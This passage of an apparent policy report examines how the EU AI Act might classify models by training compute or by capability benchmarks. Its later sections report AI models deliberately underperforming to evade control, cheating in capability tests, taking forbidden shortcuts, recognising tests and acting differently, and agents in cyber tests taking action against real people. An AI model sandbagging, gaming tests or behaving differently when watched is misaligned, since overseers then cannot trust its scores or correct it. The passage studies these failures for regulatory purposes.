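A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but hard when judging a legal argument.

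*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Neither the AI Act's threshold nor the revoked executive order's counted computation at the time of use. Tools also make models more capable without further training. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's language model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

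When a model relies on extra computation at use instead of more training, users pay for that computation every time. An attacker who needs one working design can afford this more easily than a company serving millions of customers. Leading models also improve with more attempts and better tools, so a model trained with far more compute than another usually stays ahead if both get the same help. Training compute is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether an older or smaller model can do something dangerous, because the model's abilities may keep growing after its training compute stops increasing.

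### Forecasts of how many models cross the threshold

As large training runs become common, compute thresholds capture more models that are not among the most capable. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028.

The paper first projects the world's total AI compute, which grows by a median of about 4.1 times a year. This figure combines a detailed forecast of 3.4 times a year with a historical trend of 6.3 times, giving the forecast three times as much weight. The paper then assumes that developers will use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It divides that training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one received about 90 percent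 of the training compute.

The forecast also depends on the largest model's share of all training compute. If that share is 50 percent, there can be at most two models of that size, compared with 20 if it is 5 percent. Kumar and Manning drew this share from a range of about 5 to 50 percent and ran the forecast 1,000 times.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
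|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. By contrast, the median number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest existing model stays at 14 to 16.

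Kumar and Manning tested their method by estimating how many models exceeded each threshold from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 percent intervals. This is weak support, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. There was also little to predict for the EU threshold, since no model in their data exceeded it before 2023 and only four did that year. Their figure for 2024 is a somewhat better test, as it came within one model of the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but they had used actual data to set the size of that year's largest model.

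The forecast doesn't directly give the number of models the EU will regulate. It includes models available only in other countries, such as China, and video models that may not be general-purpose. Its totals are also cumulative, so they include old models that developers may have withdrawn. But they leave out models that another company has modified heavily enough to take on legal duties, and the underlying database misses some obscure models.

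### What the public count shows

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 probably used less, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that they reached that threshold. The total was therefore probably between 33 and 55, which falls within Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025.

Much of the list rests on uncertain estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives high-precision estimates for only 9 of the 33 models, including Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok-3. It rates 14 estimates as low-precision and 10 as speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and relies on the models' performance and the developers' resources. This uncertainty affects outsiders much more than the developers, who know how many chips they used.

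Counting rules also explain some disagreements between published totals. Epoch AI counts releases built on the same large training run as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 are a single entry in its forecasts. Totals are higher if every product name is counted and much lower if only confirmed figures are accepted.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 estimate is about 10 in the slower scenario and about 80 in the faster one. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 is close to Epoch AI's central estimate, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could share its errors.

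### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent range of four to six times and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many developers no longer publish enough detail for a good estimate, so there may be larger runs unknown to outsiders.

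The following table starts with a largest training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and multiplies it by five each year. The last column assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed set of abilities by two-thirds each year, a rate within the range in the *International AI Safety Report*.

| End of | Largest run (FLOP) | Largest run as a multiple of the EU threshold | Compute needed to match the leading model of 2025 (FLOP) |
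|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 250 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1,250 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 6,250 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 31,250 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

In 2028, a model that just reaches the EU threshold has used less than 1/6,000 of the leading model's training compute. It is very unlikely to be among the most advanced models, but the law still presumes that it is. In 2029, a developer can stay below the threshold and still build a model that does everything the leading model of 2025 could do.

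If C is the compute an ability needs today, T the threshold and g the yearly efficiency gain, the ability falls below the threshold after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

With C/T = 50 and algorithms improving threefold a year (g = 3), the crossing takes about 3.6 years. It takes 5.6 years if they improve twofold a year and 1.7 years if they improve tenfold, so it could come at any time between 2027 and 2031. Shortages of money, power or chips could also slow the growth of the largest training runs. The threshold would then cover fewer lagging models, but the date when old abilities can be reached with less compute than the threshold would still depend only on the algorithms.

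### Would developers cut compute anyway?

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024). He argued that a fixed threshold would come to cover much of the industry, while a rising one would miss small developers whose models had caught up. He also argued that a threshold would give developers another reason to use less compute, which is a cost they all want to reduce even without regulation. By contrast, American banking law regulates banks more strictly if they hold more capital, which gives them a reason to stay small, but companies generally want to grow.

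Ball cited a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. In a later essay, he noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or one twenty-ninth of the estimate for GPT-4.

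Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of reducing their total compute. The fivefold annual growth in training compute supports this. Ball was therefore right about the cost of reaching a given ability, but the leading companies have not cut their largest training runs.

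A small model can match GPT-4 on a few benchmarks without being its equal in everything. Erben and colleagues report that smaller models seem to lack the flexible reasoning across subjects that larger ones have. This makes Ball's examples less alarming, though a model that is strong in only one dangerous field could still do harm.

### Decentralised training

Ball raised a different problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*: decentralised training makes it harder for outsiders to check how much compute a developer has used. In decentralised training, a developer spreads one training run over several data centres or, in the extreme case, over thousands of computers on the internet. The legal total stays the same, because the law counts operations wherever the chips are. But if data centres had to identify only customers who rent enough compute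 for a whole frontier model, a developer could split the run among three or four centres and stay below the limit at each. Ball was not sure this would be technically possible across centres with different owners.

Large companies already train models across several sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites examples from Google and OpenAI. This causes little trouble for a regulator who deals directly with the company. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites, and that building new sites and the cables between them would be hard to hide.

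Training over the ordinary internet would be harder to monitor, but it still uses far less compute than frontier training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used at the frontier. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, and at that rate they would need about five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough computers to do so this decade.

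Training over the internet also takes more compute for the same result, so a developer who used it to hide a run would have more compute to hide. To avoid constant communication, each group of computers can train alone for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with the others', but this makes learning less efficient. Going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a single data centre.

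The EU threshold, however, is much closer than the frontier. At 20-fold annual growth, training runs would go from 6 × 10^23 FLOP to the EU's 10^25 in about a year. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A volunteer network could therefore cross the EU threshold without any single company holding all the records, although its model would be well behind the leading ones.

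Reinforcement learning may make decentralised training easier, because computers need to exchange updates less often than in pre-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips and if models below the threshold remain harmless. Decentralised training could undermine the assumption about monitoring even if models below the threshold stayed harmless.

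### The Joint Research Centre's study

The paper by Erben and colleagues, from the same Joint Research Centre series as the study of reach, contains the most detailed defence of compute thresholds since these training methods spread. It is not wholly independent of the other evidence, because Heim and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, co-wrote it.

The study acknowledges that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It recommends using compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 covers too many models from earlier generations. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the higher threshold would still cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027, so it would need further increases to stay near that target. The target is based on how many models officials can examine properly,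 so models outside it are not necessarily safe.

Erben and colleagues also propose that developers count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each good move to learn from and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

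This rule counts the compute a teacher model uses for its student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. It would also exclude compute for synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although the study acknowledges that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. That exemption is sensible for measuring FLOP, since two ways of estimating the same run's compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. But if officials also used the figures to judge capability, the exemption could hide the small amount of reasoning training behind a jump in capability like that of o1-high.

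Erben and colleagues identify two developments that would make their approach fail. First, if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with further training that used little compute, training compute would no longer indicate which models had advanced. They saw no sign of this, because total training compute was still growing quickly. Second, if algorithms improved faster than training compute grew, regulators would have to lower the threshold, which would then cover many old models. This possibility is harder to dismiss, because an efficiency gain of two to six times a year overlaps with compute growth of four to six times, and the less reliable median of ten times exceeds it.

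The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 critique that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This is a fair defence of the AI Act as a whole but a weak defence of compute as a measure, because it leaves the difficult cases to official judgement.

### What compute predicts and what it does not

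Compute is still a good predictor of how well a language model predicts text. Across 231 models in data that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more compute clearly tend to have lower loss. Compute is less closely related to practical ability. It helps predict average performance across many tasks, but not performance on a particular one.

Epoch AI has used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models for which the true figure was already known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because the extra computation they perform when in use may change the relationship between training compute and scores.

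An error of this size is tolerable when one model has 50 times as much compute as another, so compute can still separate the largest current models from the great majority. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. Compute cannot rank models that differ by a factor of two or three, however, and the same amount of compute does not produce the same capability in 2028 as in 2023.

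Training compute is least informative about specialised abilities. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after targeted training that added about 2 percent to its compute. Similar training might improve a small model's knowledge of pathogens or its hacking ability while barely changing its total compute.

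## Can capabilities be measured well enough to decide a legal status?

Training compute reveals little about a model's particular abilities, so a regulator interested in those abilities has to test for them. Article 51 of the AI Act calls for such tests but doesn't specify any. The Joint Research Centre has published three studies by outside experts that could help the European Commission specify them. The studies propose a score for general capability, a way to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and a role for tests of dangerous behaviour.

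### From benchmark results to one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. It leaves open whether this is a suitable legal tool for classifying a model as posing systemic risk.

The regulator first chooses the benchmarks. Each should measure a general ability or add a skill that the others miss, and running it should cost no more than about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. It also shouldn't be saturated, which means that the best models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest six benchmarks:

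- MMLU-Pro, which asks multiple-choice questions with ten options each on many academic subjects;
- GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics collection;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises;
- a sample of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software;
- a light version of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering.

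The second step is to weight the benchmarks. The regulator collects many models' results and applies principal components analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises many measurements with a few. With four benchmarks, each model is a point in a four-dimensional space, and PCA finds the direction along which the points differ most. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, this direction gives every benchmark about equal weight, and a model's position along it measures general capability.

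The third step turns that position into a score:

score = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models in the table, sᵢ is the spread of their results, and pᵢ is the weight from PCA. Σ is the sum over all benchmarks. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. With results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula became

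score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25,

where a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, b on GPQA-diamond, c on MATH-level-5 and d on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it differ less, so each percentage point counts for more. On the common scale, each benchmark has between 23 and 26 percent of the total weight.

Finally, the regulator sets the cut-off by choosing a model that sits on the border of the regulated class. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration. Its score is

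(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98,

or 0.99 with unrounded weights. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1, would be a more realistic choice. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

To save money, a provider would run the cheapest test first. A model below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and only models that also did well enough on the science and mathematics questions would go on to the costly software tasks.

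### Three invented models

The four weights are nearly equal, so a plain average gives almost the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend it if the regulator wants the simplest method. The table below applies this average to GPT-4o and three invented models. Cedar is good at everything, Elm is best at mathematics and Fir is best at programming. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Average of all four | Average without mathematics |
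|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Cedar | 74 | 46 | 50 | 90 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Elm | 66 | 42 | 80 | 78 | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| Fir | 72 | 42 | 45 | 95 | 63.5 | 69.7 |

With all four benchmarks, Cedar and Elm score above the cut-off of 63.8 and Fir scores just below it. The full formula gives the same result. If the leading models saturate the mathematics benchmark and the regulator drops it at a six-monthly review, the cut-off rises to 69.2. Elm then leaves the regulated class and Fir enters it, although neither model has changed.

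The choice of reference model matters even more. If the regulator uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the cut-off on all four benchmarks is 59.3 and the law covers all three invented models. If it uses OpenAI's o1-preview, the cut-off is 80.3 and the law covers none of them. Statistics can't settle this choice, because it depends on how many models the law should cover and how dangerous the weakest of them is. PCA makes comparing models more orderly, but choosing the cut-off is as much a policy decision as choosing the 10^25 FLOP threshold was.

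### The trial with real models

Nine of the 33 real models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP sorts some of the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was trained with less compute than that but scored 1.11, above the cut-off. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold and scored 0.52, below the cut-off. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini, which Epoch AI thinks were probably trained below the threshold, ranked first and third.

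The ranking was fairly stable. Judging by the rank correlation Hobbhahn and colleagues report, only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order when they removed MMLU-Pro. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points had the same effect. With only two benchmarks left, up to 53 pairs changed order.

Even if the ranking is stable, a small change in a benchmark result could move a model near the cut-off across it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and a gain of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have taken it past GPT-4o. The score also leaves out some differences between models, since the first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the trial. Some of the remaining 31 percent is noise, but some comes from models that are unusually good or bad at one thing.

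Some of the data are also clearly wrong. The smallest Llama 2 model is listed at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview, but at 8.3 percent on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures. A regulator would need much cleaner data before basing legal duties on the result.

### Measuring ability by the difficulty of tasks

An average score is a poor measure of what a model can do, because scoring 70 percent on an easy benchmark shows less ability than scoring 50 percent on a hard one. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* by rating the difficulty of each task separately. They aim to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a question that comes before whether it poses systemic risk.

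They recommend a collection of more than 16,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model has rated each task with written instructions, giving it a level for every ability it demands. A legal puzzle might need a little searching, careful reading and a lot of logic. Burden and colleagues concentrate on four areas:

- attention and search;
- understanding and expressing ideas;
- learning and abstraction;
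- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A model's ability in an area is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, testers leave out tasks that demand more than level 3 in any other area. Otherwise a model might fail because it misread the question, and the testers would blame its reasoning.

Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Testing enough people at the upper levels is impractical, so they would extrapolate from easier tasks, which would leave the levels assigned to the most capable models with the least support from human data.

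The last step combines the areas into a measure of generality. An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while a harmonic mean penalises uneven models. For abilities of 6 and 2, the arithmetic mean is 4 and the harmonic mean is 3. In practice the choice hardly mattered, because the models they examined had fairly even abilities. The cut-off mattered much more, as their arithmetic means show:

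| Model | Mean ability | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |

Burden and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of 4.0 fits most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, but their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90. At that cut-off, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would count as general-purpose and GPT-4o would not, which few people who have used both would agree with. The four areas are mostly about reasoning and language, which probably favours models with reasoning training over those with broader knowledge.

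Even so, this approach has two advantages over a fixed set of benchmarks. Testers can replace old tasks with new ones and keep the same scale, so the regulator doesn't have to start again when a benchmark is saturated. The ratings also help predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't seen. When a model will solve one task and fail another, the predictions usually rank the two correctly at least 85 percent of the time. This is useful evidence that the levels measure something real, but the error rate would still be high for deciding an individual case.

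### General capability and danger in one field

A high score for general capability fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities but is much weaker evidence of danger in a particular field. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and that general benchmarks often don't reveal this. He proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and their harmful tendencies.

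His plan would first give all general-purpose models cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum level or showed warning signs would then take expensive tests in particular fields, as would models meant for high-risk uses such as medicine.

This saves money, but it partly defeats Vanschoren's purpose. A model with modest general scores but unusual skill in virology could score below the minimum, raise no warning about manipulation and never reach the biology tests. Adding a short test for each dangerous field to the first stage would reduce this risk.

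The available tests also vary widely in quality. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety data sets, many of which cover one narrow behaviour or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

Many safety benchmarks, such as AILuminate, measure how often a model complies with dangerous requests rather than what it can do. A low rate may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has learned to refuse. The Commission disregards safeguards when it considers a provider's arguments against classification, so it would need to know what the model can do without them. Refusal tests are more useful after classification, for checking whether the provider has met its duties.

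Testers can directly measure a model's ability in one field. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 models. On cyberattacks, AISI found that the openly published models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A legal test that covered models within a certain distance of the frontier could measure that distance in months for each field.

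A regulator can know that one model is better than another at cyberattacks without knowing whether either is too dangerous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the points at which AI companies say they would act. Magic's threshold is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Google's is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, which leaves open how much uplift is too much. Jackson and colleagues find that many thresholds rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks.

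One proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. For phishing, it could combine test results for a model's messages with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how well filters would block it. This comes closer to measuring the risk the law addresses than a benchmark score does. But several of the probabilities would be expert guesses, and a provider could dispute each of them.

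### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a respected test can lose its value. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Hobbhahn and colleagues included it in their proposed set in 2025. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the test.

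OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In some, a model could solve the stated problem and still fail because the automatic checks accepted only a function name that the task description never mentioned. Other checks required fixes for bugs that the description left out.

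The second problem was contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible.

Faulty checks make models look weaker, and contamination makes them look stronger. These errors may partly cancel out in an industry-wide average, but not for every model. If a regulator had used this benchmark, it might have designated one company's model because the model had memorized the answers, and failed to designate another company's better model because a check rejected its correct repairs.

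The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would not have caught the problem. The best score was 80.9 percent when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Even if all 82 faulty questions were impossible and the regulator lowered the maximum to 83.6 percent, the leading model would still have been more than one point below it. A regulator would have to audit the questions regularly as well as watch the scores.

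Keeping test questions secret is the obvious protection against contamination, and Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for it. But they also want providers to be able to test their own models, which requires public questions. A regulator could publish one set for providers to practise on and keep a second, similar set secret for official decisions. A model that did much better on the public set would probably have seen some of the answers.

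### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

The trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues contains an example of failed elicitation. DeepSeek-V3 ranked fifth of 33 models, but DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, ranked 31st because it kept using up its token allowance before giving an answer. R1 was already famous, so everyone involved could see that something had gone wrong. If an unknown model from a small company had ranked that low, an official might have concluded that it was weak.

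Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a regulator doesn't need to draw out a model's full ability, because it only has to compare models with one another. This is true if the same test setting holds every model back about equally. The setting clearly did not do so in their trial, and a tight limit on answer length is likely to hold reasoning models back the most.

A genuine high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only show that the testers failed to bring it out. The Commission can therefore rely more safely on benchmarks when it designates a capable model below the compute threshold than when a provider uses low scores to contest the presumption. A provider contesting the presumption also supplies the evidence itself and benefits from a low score.

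A provider could deliberately make its model score low on capability tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. That argument is convincing for well-known public tests, but not for a confidential test of whether a model can help with weapons, where a low score is good publicity. They add that if the regulator gets a much better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result should count.

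Models may also underperform on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI saw models do so when prompted, though not spontaneously. AISI's finding dates from December 2025, before the current models existed.

Even when providers are honest, differences in test settings can also change scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "flawed" and says Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems. A model that solved 400 of the 484 would score 82.6 percent, but only 80 percent if the 16 omitted problems counted as failures. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made major improvements to the software that lets models work on the problems, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

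Safety precautions can also change the test setting. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyberattack tests because a real attacker would have it. After agents in one test took action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most work around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These changes were sensible, but a model tested under the new rules may do worse than an equally capable one under the old rules.

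A high score can also overstate a model's capabilities. AISI has found that models sometimes cheat in capability tests and warns that its monitoring may miss some cases. Testers who look only at the final score could credit a model with solving a problem it had bypassed.

### Models that recognise a test

Models now often detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. One Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. But testers can't count on such remarks. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

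*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

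A small experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

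These findings make it hard to correct for test recognition. The direction and size of the effect seem to depend on the model and on what it infers the testers want, so a regulator probably could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested is a greater threat to tests of behaviour than to tests of general capability. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, so the main danger is that it deliberately underperforms, whereas it can pass an honesty test by being honest only during the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, because each method misses something. Monitoring in use comes too late to decide a model's status before release.

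### What a court would need from a capability test

Article 51 requires only that the tools for evaluating capabilities be "appropriate". If a provider challenged its classification, a court would have to decide whether the test was good enough to support legal duties and fines. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which Vanschoren quotes, calls for tests that are accurate in their own setting, apply to the real world and give consistent results when repeated. The draft was about providers' tests, but a court could reasonably hold the Commission to the same standard.

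The provider needs to know the method in advance. The Commission could publish the benchmarks, the scoring formula, the reference model and the reasons for choosing it, and still keep some test questions secret. An independent expert could inspect those questions for the court. If the Commission changed the reference model every six months, it would also have to specify which version applied to a model already in training.

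To make the test repeatable, the Commission would have to fix the model version, the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify much of this. For three of their four question sets, they would average three runs, because a model's answers vary between runs. Burden and colleagues would also reword the questions slightly, to check that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

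The Commission should state the likely error as well. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model solves half of the 50 software tasks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose as a sample, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points, and the usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 14 points either way. Averaging several tests reduces the margin. If each of the four benchmarks in the earlier example had 200 questions, the margin for the average would be about 3 points. Cedar, Elm and Fir are all closer than that to the cut-off of 63.8, so the test could not confidently place any of them above or below it.

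The Commission could clearly show that a model is above the cut-off only if the model averaged roughly 67 percent or more, and a provider could clearly show that it is below only if it averaged under about 61 percent. Between those figures, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, because neither side could meet it. This margin accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. It excludes errors from contamination and poor elicitation, which the case of DeepSeek-R1 shows can be far larger.

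Giving the provider a chance to reply is the best protection against such mistakes. The Commission already has to hear a provider and give it access to the file before rejecting its arguments against classification. For the provider to be able to check a capability test, the file should include records of what the model did on each task. DeepSeek's engineers could have seen from just a few of these records that R1 was running out of tokens. Records from biology or cyberattack tests may contain dangerous information, so the Commission might have to show them only to a few cleared experts.

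Tests of general capability can probably meet these requirements for models well above or below a cut-off, where they would be better evidence than compute. For models near the cut-off, the regulator would also need a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Tests of dangerous abilities in a single field are less ready, because the regulator must also show that the ability would make a serious attack more likely. A strong result in such a test is a good reason to investigate a model or designate it provisionally, but it would not yet be enough by itself to support a permanent status.

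## What developers can know in advance

Testers can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. A company deciding whether to start a training run wants to know which legal duties the finished model will carry, because those duties affect the cost of building and securing it. How early it can find out depends on the criterion for designation.

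### Four moments in development

Developers learn in stages how much compute a model will need, according to a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how large the model will be and the most compute it could use. One to three months before, it has a design and a planned amount of data. Trial runs in the last few weeks make the estimate more reliable, and between two weeks and a few days before training, the developer commits its chips to a final plan. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at that last stage, when the estimate is good and the main expense still lies ahead. They are not quite consistent about the date, since another passage puts it three to four weeks before training.

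The table compares what a developer can establish under each kind of criterion.

| Criterion | Planning the run | During training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
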